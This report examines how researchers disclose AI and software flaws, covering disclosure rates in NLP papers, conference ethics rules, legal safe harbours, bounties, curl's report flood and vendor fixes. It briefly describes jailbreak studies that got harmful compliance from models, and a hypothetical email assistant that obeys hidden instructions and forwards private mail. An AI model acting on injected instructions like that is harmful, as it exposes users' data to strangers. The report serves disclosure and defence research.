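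| Review | Papers read | Papers with something to report | Papers that mention reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lent and colleagues | 80 | Not counted | 0 |
| Happe and Cito: new vulnerabilities | 54 | 1 | 1 |
| Happe and Cito: jailbreaks | 54 | 9 | 0 |
| Sri Ramulu and colleagues | 1,154 | Not counted | 257 |

Part of the gap between the two fields may come from writing habits. Some of the security researchers whom Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed keep a section on ethics or disclosure in the template they use for every paper. An NLP researcher without such a template could notify a developer and not think to mention it. Habit alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but nobody has asked the researchers who wrote the 80 NLP papers whether they notified developers.

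### Reasons for not telling the developer

A researcher may decide not to notify a developer because the technique is already known. For *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) ran 15 automated conversations with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Four conversations ended in a jailbreak, but Owiredu-Ashley didn't notify the companies, because the jailbreaks relied on widely known ways of presenting a request and revealed no new technical vulnerability.

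This is a good reason if the developer could reproduce and fix the problem from what is already public. Repeated reports of the same wording against the same model only add to the triage queue. But a developer can know about a technique without knowing that it works on its newest model, especially if it believes recent training dealt with the problem. In Owiredu-Ashley's experiment, three of the four jailbreaks worked on the first attempt. All three AI judges gave the responses the maximum score for harmful compliance, which a developer would probably want to know about a current model.

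Owiredu-Ashley also withheld the exact prompts because they could help attackers. If attackers could learn something new from the prompts, the developer probably could too. So although the technique was already known, that was a weak reason for keeping the results from the companies. The evidence was thin, since the study ran only one conversation for each combination of model and harmful request, and a developer might have struggled to reproduce the results. That would justify a short, cautious report.

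Lent and colleagues suggest several other obstacles, which they infer from how the field works. First, a flaw in a model may have no quick fix, because removing it could require expensive retraining. But developers can act on a report even when no patch exists. After researchers found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset for training AI models, its maintainers took it offline. Developers who had trained models on it could then decide whether to retrain them.

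Some open models also have no active maintainer. Lent and colleagues advise researchers to try to report flaws anyway, by emailing the model's authors or posting on its download page. An email is worth sending, but a public post also alerts attackers, so it is closer to full disclosure than to coordinated disclosure. For a serious flaw, the researcher would do better to find a private contact at the hosting platform.

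NLP researchers are also under pressure to test their methods on many models, which makes disclosure harder because each notification requires a personal exchange with the organisation responsible. Someone who finds a transferable flaw in 12 models may reasonably put off 12 separate conversations. This explains why a researcher might notify only the most exposed developers, but not why they would notify none.

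Security researchers also have practical reasons for not reporting flaws through the usual process. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026), some said that earlier bad experiences with a vendor, such as a broken agreement on when to publish, can justify departing from that process. One researcher in Sri Ramulu and colleagues' study said it can be hard to find out who maintains affected open-source software. Legal fears, a lack of payment and the effort involved can also discourage people from reporting.

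### What security conferences require

Some conferences now tell authors to notify vendors of the vulnerabilities they find. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) quotes the 2025 rules of two leading conferences. The organisers of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) considered a disclosure window of 45 to 90 days before publication consistent with authors' ethical obligations. USENIX Security was stricter, expecting authors to notify vendors, or an organisation that coordinates disclosure, as soon as they discovered a vulnerability. Authors who hadn't done so by submission had to give convincing ethical reasons for the delay, or the conference could reject the paper or ask for revisions.

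By 2026, expectations of coordinated disclosure were common. Happe and Cito compared the rules of six security conferences and found that four, including IEEE S&P and USENIX Security, required or encouraged coordinated disclosure where it was relevant. The other two did not mention it. All six reserved the right to reject papers over ethics.

USENIX Security has changed its broader ethics rules every year since 2025. The *Announcement and Call for Papers* for that year introduced new ethics guidelines and an extra page for discussing ethics, and the conference made that discussion compulsory for every paper. For 2026, USENIX required a separate appendix called "Ethical Considerations". Authors had to attest that they had read the guidelines and believed their research was ethical, and the chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix had the wrong name. For 2027, USENIX has made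 the appendix optional but strongly encourages it, and may still reject papers on ethical grounds.

USENIX's calls for papers for both 2026 and 2027 allow authors to disclose vulnerabilities to vendors while their papers are under review, so anonymous review is not a valid reason to leave a flaw unreported.

The rules still don't cover a lot of AI research, because they apply only to papers submitted to those conferences. All 80 papers in Lent and colleagues' review came from other venues, in NLP. Lent and colleagues say authors there must follow the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, but they consider the code too general to settle every case. Researchers who only post preprints don't have to follow any conference's rules.

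The wording of disclosure rules can also leave out jailbreaks. In their 2025 rules, IEEE S&P and USENIX Security ask authors to disclose "vulnerabilities", so an author who regards a jailbreak as ordinary model behaviour can conclude that the rules don't apply. Owiredu-Ashley used similar reasoning. Happe and Cito want authors to report bypassed safeguards to the model's provider and vulnerabilities to the software vendor. Naming jailbreaks in the rules would remove the ambiguity, but developers would also receive many reports that researchers aren't supposed to submit under the developers' own policies.

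### Whether disclosure rose after the rules

No published study appears to compare disclosure rates before and after a conference introduced a rule. The closest is by Hantke and colleagues, who searched papers from four leading security conferences between 2000 and 2024 for words related to research ethics. These words were mostly absent until the late 2000s. By 2024, they appeared in 22.3% of papers, ranging from 16.5% at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) to 28.3% at USENIX Security.

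USENIX Security was also the first of the four to mention ethics in its call for papers, in 2013, while CCS first did so in 2017. That fits the idea that rules make a difference, but IEEE S&P also started in 2017 and had the second-highest share in 2024. Hantke and colleagues warn that the rise may partly reflect growth in fields such as human-centred security, where researchers already discussed ethics. They also counted ethics vocabulary, which a paper about interviews with patients can use often without involving a vulnerability.

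The method also affects the numbers. Sri Ramulu and colleagues read papers from the same four conferences in the same year and found some discussion of ethics in 27% of them, about five percentage points more than the keyword search. A researcher who searched by keyword before a rule took effect and read the papers afterward could therefore find an increase even if reporting had not changed.

Hantke and colleagues left 2025 out of their count because USENIX Security made ethics discussions compulsory that year. The conference rejected more than 20% of submissions in its first round, mainly because they lacked an ethics section. The requirement gives researchers a strong reason to write that section, but it may not change whether they contact a vendor.

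Suppose 100 papers each describe a reportable flaw. For 40 of them, the researchers notify the developer, but only 20 of those papers say so. If a new rule makes all 40 say so, the measured disclosure rate doubles from 20% to 40%, though developers receive no more reports. If the rule also persuades researchers on 10 more papers to notify the developer and say so, the measured rate rises to 50%. Only those 10 extra notifications could lead to a fix that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and a count of disclosure statements can't distinguish them from the 20 that previously went unmentioned.

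Hantke and colleagues' interviews with 20 security researchers suggest that compulsory ethics sections produce both boilerplate and reflection. Two junior researchers admitted copying wording from other papers or using a language model to write the section. But more than half said ethics sections helped them reflect on their work, and one reported thinking more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference.

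An ethics section often comes too late to change an experiment, but it can still prompt a researcher to notify a vendor. Interviewees said that authors can often fix a missing disclosure while responding to reviewers, but can't undo the mistreatment of study participants. A conference rule would most plausibly change conduct by leading a reviewer to ask whether the vendor knows, so that the author reports the flaw before the paper comes out. Hantke and colleagues don't count how often this happens.

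Reviewers can also do little to check the answer. One told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that a reviewer can't determine whether research was ethical, only whether the authors "address the ethics issues in their write-up". A dated copy of the message to the vendor would be better evidence of disclosure than a statement in the paper.

Happe and Cito regard the 54 papers they reviewed as a baseline, because most predate the 2026 rules. They expect authors to meet most of the new requirements by writing more about stakeholders and possible harms. They also expect disclosure rules to apply to few papers about agents that carry out attacks, since these agents mostly automate known attacks and seldom find new vulnerabilities. If they are right, a later review could find many more ethics sections but still no reported jailbreaks.

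USENIX Security's appendix becomes optional in 2027, which will allow another comparison. If disclosure statements then become less common, that would suggest the requirement affected what researchers wrote. Someone would have to check whether vendors also received fewer reports to find out if it affected whether researchers reported flaws to them.

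## Legal protection, payment and easier reporting as incentives

Conference rules apply only to researchers who submit papers. Companies can encourage others to report by promising not to take legal action (a safe harbour), paying for valid reports or making reports quicker to file. Interviews with researchers show that fear of legal trouble has stopped them from reporting some flaws, but nobody seems to have measured whether a safe harbour changes that. Payment attracts reports, but many are worthless, and raising an existing reward seems to add few good ones. There is almost no evidence on easier reporting, since the most ambitious tool for it came out only in July 2026.

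### Why testing a model can break the rules

Researchers can often install ordinary software on their own computers and test it for flaws. Most leading AI models run on the developer's servers and require an account, so the developer decides who can test them. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* how this control deters well-meaning testers. A company's usage policy forbids users from seeking certain kinds of output, but a researcher can't check whether a model refuses forbidden requests without making some. Doing so breaks the terms of service, and the company can then close the researcher's account or take legal action.

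Losing an account can harm researchers more than a legal threat, because they need the same access for their other work. The 2024 paper cites cases in which companies suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Longpre and his co-authors therefore asked for a legal safe harbour, which would rule out lawsuits over good-faith research, and a "technical" one, which would protect accounts from suspension. To keep attackers from claiming the same protection, companies could let universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers, or hear appeals after a suspension.

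The evidence that researchers were holding back came from informal discussions among the co-authors and their colleagues. Some people shared findings only with close contacts, delayed disclosure or studied less serious problems than they might have. Many of the co-authors tested models themselves and stood to benefit from a safe harbour. Their account also dates from March 2024, so it is more useful for understanding how the terms deter testing than for estimating how often they do so now.

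Researchers also face legal risks. *A Researcher’s Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) covers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US anti-hacking law, along with contract law, copyright and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which restricts people from getting round digital locks. Fraud law is another risk, according to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), but consent from the company under study can remove most of these risks. A safe harbour gives that consent in advance to anyone who follows the rules.

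### Researchers who kept quiet

The best evidence on how legal risk affects researchers is Park and Thomas (2026), *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*. They interviewed 36 researchers in the UK and the US who had experienced legal risk, and eight professionals who support such researchers. The researchers described 130 projects and incidents spanning more than three decades. The interviews took 54 hours and ran from November 2024 to January 2026, according to *Above the Parapets*, a summary by the advocacy group disclose.io.

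*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) describes researchers who abandoned projects, withheld findings or avoided whole subjects. Some "stockpiled" vulnerabilities, meaning they found flaws but told nobody because they feared the legal consequences. A stranger offered one of them a large sum for the stockpile and a promise of silence, and the researcher says they were tempted but refused. Stockpiling is the most relevant finding for disclosure policies because these researchers had already done the hard work of finding a flaw and only had to report it.

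The study can't show how common any of this is, because Park and Thomas chose people who had experienced legal risk and describe their analysis as qualitative. Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection and which Park and Thomas recommend to companies, claims that stockpiling is happening "at scale", but 36 interviews of this kind can't establish that. Many of the incidents also predate today's AI products. Legal risk doesn't always keep researchers silent, since some felt a duty to report what they found despite it.

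Participants named contract law by far the most often as a source of legal risk, because essential research can breach a service's terms. The CFAA and the DMCA came next, followed by defamation, the UK's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Researchers also pointed to the DMCA and the CFAA in twenty earlier interviews by Joseph Lorenzo Hall and Stan Adams, described in Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*. The prominence of contract law is encouraging because companies can waive their own terms without new legislation.

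Participants also said that a legal threat is disruptive and expensive even when its basis is weak and the company never follows through. A researcher who would win in court still has to find a lawyer and may lose months of work. A promise of legal protection made before testing starts therefore helps researchers more than a good defence afterwards.

For *Under Pressure*, the journalists Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists online from December 2025 to January 2026. Among the researchers, 52% had received a legal threat. Of the respondents who had received one, 63% did not retract or change their work. Yet 44% of respondents said that fear of threats, which could include threats from criminals, had affected their research or reporting.

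The 63% figure measures how people reacted after someone threatened them. It leaves out those who stayed silent to avoid a threat, so it shouldn't reassure anyone about disclosure. Doe and Whittaker also found that employers sometimes decided to retract because they didn't want to fight a lawsuit. The survey advertised for respondents on security websites and social media, so people with a story to tell may have been more likely to answer. Its results also give two figures for the share of respondents who had faced a legal threat, about half and 69%. The higher figure probably comes from a smaller group who answered that question.

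*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* describes many academics who never consider legal risk, or who assume that their university's ethics board has dealt with it. A safe harbour could protect them from legal trouble they didn't expect, but it wouldn't lead them to report more, because the law wasn't holding them back. It can increase reporting only among people who know about the risk, fear it and believe the company's promise.

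### What a safe harbour can't promise

HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research, published in January 2026, gives companies standard wording for promising researchers legal protection. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, a company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorised research.

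The promise applies only to AI systems the company owns or controls, which is a serious limit because so many products run on another company's model. Suppose a shop adopts the safe harbour for a customer service chatbot built on a large developer's model. A researcher who jailbreaks the chatbot has the shop's permission, but the developer has promised nothing. If the developer objects, the shop can help the researcher but can't make the developer drop a claim. No company can stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, either. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but Pisaniello and colleagues found that researchers doubt such improvements will last, since many depend on informal decisions or non-binding guidance.

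HackerOne doesn't appear to have published how many companies have adopted the AI version. Even a high number would only show that companies were willing to make the promise. To show that the promise works, someone would need to find researchers who reported a flaw because of it.

Legislators could offer protection that binds more than one company. But when disclose.io reviewed ten AI bills in seven states, including measures that are now law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut, it found no safe harbour for authorised, good-faith security research that uses a frontier model (*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, 2026).

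Disclose.io's finding covers only people who use a model as a tool, for example to sort through the results of a scan of a client's network. It doesn't settle how the bills treat someone who reports a flaw in the model itself. The bills place no duties on researchers and create no new offences for them. Connecticut's law goes a little further by defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation, so an authorised test doesn't count as one.

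Disclose.io worries that developers with a legal duty to guard against cyberattacks will refuse more requests that merely resemble hacking. The group calls this an inference and acknowledges that developers were refusing such requests before the bills existed. If it is right, researchers would have worse tools and find fewer flaws, but this would not affect whether they report the flaws they find.

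### How much a bigger reward buys

A bounty compensates researchers for their time and gives them a reason to test one company's product over another's. The economic evidence comes from ordinary software. In *Hacking for Good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) used HackerOne's data to estimate that a 10% larger reward brings the median programme only about 1% to 2% more valid reports, an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2.

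Suppose a company pays $1,000 each for 100 valid reports a year and then doubles the reward. If the elasticity holds over a change that large, it will receive between 107 and 115 reports, and its bill will rise from $100,000 to between $214,000 and $230,000. Each extra report will cost roughly $9,000 to $16,000, because the company also pays double for the 100 reports it would have received anyway. That may be worth paying for a severe flaw, but doubling the reward is a poor way to get more reports in general.

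The estimate covers companies that already pay, so it can't show how many reports a company would lose by paying nothing. It also may not apply well to AI flaws. For example, OpenAI recently doubled its reward for a universal biological jailbreak to $50,000. That reward is aimed at a small group of specialists, who may respond differently from people hunting for website bugs.

Maillart and colleagues (2017), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public bounty programmes and found that researchers move on to newly launched ones, because each further bug in the same product is harder for them to find and rewards don't rise fast enough to make up for it. A new AI bounty may therefore get a burst of reports partly by drawing researchers away from older programmes. Developers replace their models every few months, which might keep researchers interested for longer, but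 that is a guess.

Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, which is about 12 a month. The count doesn't include jailbreaks, and some of the finders would have reported the flaws for free. It also omits the reports that OpenAI rejected, so it can't be used to estimate how much work each valid report took.

The largest public trial of paying people to report flaws in a model's behaviour took place at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in August 2024 (McGregor et al., *To Err is AI*, 2024). In the trial, 495 hackers looked for failures in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the model's safety programme judged the submissions and paid participants who showed that the model's documentation needed to disclose more about its purpose, abilities or hazards.

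This avoided having to decide what counts as a flaw, because participants could compare the model's behaviour with the claims in its documentation. It also gave the developer something quick to fix, since correcting a document is easier than retraining a model. The exercise shows that hundreds of people will test a model for behavioural flaws when given a setting, rules and some prize money. It doesn't show how much the money mattered, because nobody ran the same event without prizes and people at a hacker conference are already inclined to look for flaws.

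### curl before and after its bounty

Payment also attracts people who have nothing to report, and AI has made it easy for them to write convincing reports. The best-documented case is curl, an open-source data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices and has a small team of maintainers. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), its founder, Daniel Stenberg, credits the bounty he launched in 2019 with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, for more than $100,000 in rewards. In most years, over 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5% as AI-generated "slop" increased.

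Stenberg first tried to filter the reporters. According to LWN, he added a form that asked them to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He mocked them in public, which helped a little. At the end of January 2026, he stopped paying for reports and moved reporting from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub.

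Reports then fell sharply, but Stenberg had changed both the payment and the platform, so no one could tell which change was responsible. GitHub was badly suited to handling the reports, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a bounty. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all of them were written with AI, and the share of real vulnerabilities had recovered. The table combines this with the comparison to 2024 in his later post *The pressure*, and scales the yearly rate of reports so that 2024 equals 100.

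| Period | Bounty | Reports | Share confirmed | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yes | 100 | About 15% | About 15 |
| 2025 | Yes | 200–250 | Below 5% | Fewer than 13 |
| From March 2026 | No | 400–500 | 15–16% | 60–80 |

The number of reports to curl doubled in 2025, but the number of confirmed vulnerabilities probably didn't rise and may have fallen. After the bounty ended, curl received at least four times as many real vulnerabilities as in 2024 without paying for any of them. When someone asked Stenberg, who posts as bagder, what he had changed, he answered that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". AI tools had become good enough to find real flaws, and that mattered far more than whether curl paid for reports.

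The bounty may not explain the bad reports either. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid for reports, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that the number of reports they received had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose. Stenberg still suspects that money was a large part of the cause, but can't explain why curl was affected more than the others.

Good reports are a burden too. In *The pressure*, Stenberg describes receiving more than one a day. He has to check each one and, if the bug is real, write a patch, trace when the bug appeared and draft a public warning. He was working longer hours than ever, though all the vulnerabilities found in his project in the last few years were of low or medium severity. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen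 a similar trend.

In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, described a "seemingly unending deluge" on a security mailing list. He was tempted to stop keeping AI-found vulnerabilities private until they were fixed, because he assumed anyone else could find them as easily. Replying in the thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Greg Dahlman (2026) pointed out that AI speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them. He argued that making flaws public before a fix would only interrupt maintainers more often.

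Curl responded by accepting no vulnerability reports in July, by form or by email, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he called the result "fine". He had feared an avalanche of reports when the form reopened on 3 August, but only seven arrived in the first week, one of them a real, low-severity vulnerability, as he noted in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*.

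Seven reports a week is about the normal rate. At more than one report a day, a month's closure should have held back at least 30, and if researchers had saved them up, many would have arrived in that week. The closure therefore seems to have reduced the number of reports, not just delayed them. Researchers may have found other projects, lost interest or never looked for flaws. Fewer reports are probably an acceptable risk for curl because its recent flaws have been minor, but the risk would be greater for a project with more serious flaws.

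AI developers have more staff than curl, but a jailbreak is harder to reproduce than a bug in curl's code, and anyone can use a chatbot to produce hundreds of supposed jailbreaks. This helps explain the restrictions in AI bounties, such as OpenAI's 50% threshold and the invitation-only programmes for universal jailbreaks.

### One form for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to make reporting easier. They first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously, which matters to anyone worried about legal threats. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms varied greatly in length.

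| Reporting form | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic's bounty | 5 | 9–20 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 |
| Google's AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 |

FLARE-AI saves little typing for a flaw in a single company's model, since OpenAI and Anthropic already require fewer fields than it does. It saves more for transferable flaws, because reporting one to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC means filling in at least 30 required fields on four forms, compared with six on FLARE-AI. The tool also suggests recipients based on the systems affected, so researchers don't have to work out who should receive the report.

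FLARE-AI opens with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, FLARE-AI directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other answers determine which further questions appear. People can then download the finished report and send it themselves, or choose recipients from a list.

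Short forms suit reporters, but they often leave out what recipients need for triage. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they also wanted to know whether the reporter had already gone public or was about to, but only CERT/CC and Google asked about this. FLARE-AI makes most of its detailed questions optional so that a hurried reporter can skip them, and Longpre and colleagues accept that some recipients will have to ask the reporter for more information.

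After curl's experience, the bigger worry is volume. If ten people each send a weak report to 12 organisations, they create 120 items to triage. Under the old system, most of them would have given up after the first form or two. FLARE-AI removes the effort that discourages careless researchers as well as careful ones. Its structured reports might offset the extra volume by helping recipients sort them automatically and spot duplicates, but only if recipients build the software to do so.

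Before the launch, security researchers tried early versions of the tool by filing reports on real flaws they had already found. They found ambiguous terms and questions with no "unknown" option, which the team then fixed. These sessions tested whether people could use the form. Because everyone in them had agreed to file a report, they couldn't show whether the tool would lead people to report flaws they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

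When Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations, so reporters had to send their reports to the others themselves. Its creators don't seem to have published usage figures since. These may be hard to collect because FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports. That protects the people who file them, but it leaves recipients to count the reports they receive.

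## How AI developers respond to reports

AI companies do not always act on the reports they receive. In each of two large cases, researchers reported a single flaw to many AI vendors. In one, a third of the vendors formally acknowledged the risk. In the other, about one in seven had deployed a fix after five months. Individual companies have sometimes repaired a reported flaw, and the clearest examples are changes to the software around a model. No published study appears to show whether AI vendors with disclosure policies respond better than those without.

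### From the inbox to the retest

A vendor has to receive the report, reproduce the problem, judge its severity, find the team responsible, make a change and check that it worked. Reports about ordinary software also fail at each of these steps, but several of the steps are harder when the flaw is in a model.

Some reports are never delivered or answered. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), a study of private data that web services exposed through links in text messages, lists 27 services that the researchers couldn't reach and 132 that never replied. One service's published key for encrypting reports had expired nearly three years earlier. At another, the researchers spent 15 minutes on the phone explaining the problem to a representative and then a manager, who promised to follow up but didn't. When AI vendors have separate addresses for security and model behaviour, researchers may also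 send a report to the wrong one.

A flaw that appears only some of the time takes more work to reproduce. If an input causes a failure with probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Someone who tries the input ten times has only a 40% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 5% of the time, so they will probably conclude that the report is wrong. They would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 1% of the time. A script can run those quickly, but someone still has to decide which outputs count as failures, and the model may have changed since the researcher tested it.

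When vendors judge severity, they tend to dismiss reports of unfamiliar flaws. In 2021, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson at Cambridge were reporting Trojan Source, a way to write source code that a computer interprets differently from how it appears to a human reviewer. Five of the first 13 organisations they told had outsourced the handling of reports to HackerOne or Bugcrowd. As Boucher (2024) recounts in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, the platforms often replied within hours but closed many of the reports as harmless. Their staff worked to a scope set by the client and were good at spotting well-known kinds of bug. When the researchers asked for a client employee to review a report, the employee usually agreed that it was relevant.

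Flaws in models have a shorter history than most software bugs, so the staff who first handle reports have fewer past cases to compare them with. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) predicted that severity scores, identifiers and recommended fixes would all need to change for machine learning. It also reported that researchers usually published attacks without warning anyone, which would have given developers little practice at handling reports.

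Even a vendor that takes a flaw seriously may think someone else should fix it. Either a programming language or a code editor could block Trojan Source, so the developers of each could hold the others responsible. Oracle, which maintains Java, closed the report as "Not a Bug" because the Java team doesn't make tools for reviewing code. AI products offer more opportunities to shift responsibility. A company's email assistant may use one developer's model, another's software for connecting the model to a mailbox, and a third company's mail service, and each of the three could reasonably say that another should fix a flaw.

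Sometimes the organisation that has to keep a system secure can't repair it. *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (Van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij, 2023) reports that outsiders could send email that appeared to come from Dutch government bodies. Government rules required those bodies to secure their email, but the flaw was in the systems of their web hosting companies, which had no such duty. The researchers told seven hosting companies about the flaw, and one fixed it. Most of the others didn't reply or said the behaviour was by design. A shop that runs a chatbot on someone else's model is in much the same position as those government bodies.

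### Four meanings of "fixed"

Suppose an email assistant follows instructions hidden in a message and forwards private mail to a stranger. The developer could change the code so that the assistant can't send anything until the user confirms it. This works no matter how the attacker words the message, unless the user confirms without reading.

The developer could instead add a filter that looks for hidden instructions in incoming mail. The filter will catch messages like those its designers anticipated, miss some others, and occasionally block harmless mail. Retraining the model to ignore such instructions may also protect against wordings nobody has reported, but it costs more, takes longer and can change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks. The cheapest option is to block only the reported message.

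A vendor can describe any of these as a fix, and a researcher who resends the original message may see it fail in all four cases. To tell them apart, the researcher has to try new wordings and repeat them enough times. As with reproducing a flaw, ten attempts without a success prove little. It takes 299 in a row to be 95% confident that the attack works less than 1% of the time. If the developer has blocked only one of a hundred working variants, the fix will look complete to a researcher who retests that variant, even though the other 99 still work.

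Partial fixes are common in ordinary software too. Trojan Source had three variants. According to Boucher, the code-hosting sites GitHub and Bitbucket added protection against one of them, and GitLab added protection against two. The team behind LLVM, which underlies a popular compiler, put its warnings in a separate checking tool, so they help only the programmers who run it. Boucher describes all of these changes as patches.

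A vendor may also refuse a fix because of its drawbacks. The maintainers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, pointed out that a mistaken warning would appear only when a program was already running and could cause problems for its users. They recommended scanning tools instead. Developers of AI models face a similar choice, since a stricter safeguard will also block some innocent questions.

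Developers seem to fix flaws in the ordinary code of AI products fairly often. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) follows 53 vulnerabilities in MCP servers, the connectors through which AI models use outside tools and data. Maintainers gave 33 of them high-priority fixes and eight low-priority ones, so 77% got at least some mitigation. They answered nine reports without mitigating the flaw and ignored three. Flaws that stayed unpatched had been exposed for 92 days on average.

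The repairs took an average of 37 days. Google Chrome's experienced security team took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix bugs reported by outsiders in 2026, according to *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026). The figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is a mean and the other a median, and the MCP study counts from the first public report. Still, maintainers of AI connectors don't look drastically slower than Chrome at fixing bugs in their own code. There are no equivalent figures for jailbreaks, and retraining a model changes so much at once that outsiders can't tell which report, if any, prompted the retraining.

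### One flaw, many vendors

When a researcher reports the same flaw to many vendors, the results include the companies that did nothing, which individual success stories leave out. For this reason, Boucher and Anderson's *Talking Trojan* (2022) treats the Trojan Source disclosure as a natural experiment. Boucher and Anderson reported the flaw to 13 organisations in July and August 2021. CERT/CC, the coordination centre, later helped them bring the total to 19, and they disclosed the flaw publicly on 1 November, 99 days after the first report.

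Krebs on Security (2021) reported that all 19 teams told in advance confirmed receipt, but only nine had committed to a patch by publication. Most of the affected teams eventually acted, some after prodding. The team behind the programming language Julia, which wasn't told in advance, made its change after the public release.

Following up on the reports took much more work than sending them. Boucher says that answering questions from the first 13 recipients became a full-time job for several weeks. A tool such as FLARE-AI can shorten the reporting but not the follow-up.

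Bounties can also hinder coordination. Eleven of the 19 recipients had bounty programmes and five paid, including two that had at first declined. Companies typically don't pay for flaws they hear about through CERT/CC, so a researcher who wants the money has a reason to tell the paying companies first. The same would apply to a transferable flaw in AI models if only some developers paid for it.

The Cambridge researchers had also told four suppliers of large language-processing systems about a related flaw, Bad Characters, but the response was much weaker. When the researchers gave a talk on both cases in 2022, only Google had done anything, though Microsoft later began working on a fix, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security group's blog. Four suppliers is a tiny sample, but the same researchers reported related flaws to both groups in the same year, so differences in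 the quality of the reports are unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers suggest that data scientists have a different culture from programmers, that large models cost more to rebuild and test, and that the press paid less attention to attacks on machine learning.

In a larger AI case, *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that someone watching a user's encrypted traffic to a chatbot could often identify the subject of the user's questions. The researchers began notifying providers in June. OpenAI and xAI had acted by the end of August, Mistral followed in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to make changes, for various reasons, and several never responded despite repeated attempts to contact them. The researchers held back publication until November.

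McDonald and Bar Or say they notified 28 providers. Four made repairs, which would be a rate of 14%. The total of 28 is doubtful, because they also tested 28 models, which only 11 companies hosted. If the 28 refers to models, the repair rate is four out of 11, or 36%. They also thank Meta for its help, and Meta isn't one of the 11, so the true number of companies is at least 12. Both researchers worked at Microsoft, whose security response centre helped them contact the vendors. Outside researchers might have got fewer replies, and Microsoft's own fix is weak evidence of how it responds to them.

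Some providers may have had good reasons to decline. Google's and Amazon's models were harder to attack than most. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already sent text to users in larger batches, probably for reasons unrelated to security, which gives some protection. Stronger defences also have drawbacks, and one that McDonald and Bar Or tested doubles or triples the amount of traffic.

The repairs were also incomplete. OpenAI and Microsoft padded their replies with random filler. Padding lowered the attack's score against one Microsoft-hosted model from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% means perfect identification of the subject. McDonald and Bar Or think the attack is probably no longer practical with current techniques, but better ones could change that. They don't report before-and-after tests of the fixes at OpenAI, Mistral or xAI, so those three count as repairs largely because the companies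 made a change.

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports successful prompt injection attacks on all 63 AI email assistants tested. The researchers notified 67 vendors, and 22 formally acknowledged the risk. These were the makers of all four major frameworks, which developers use to build such assistants, and of 18 of the 63 applications (29%). Framework makers have their own code to defend and many programmers who depend on it, while an application maker can wait for the framework or the model to improve.

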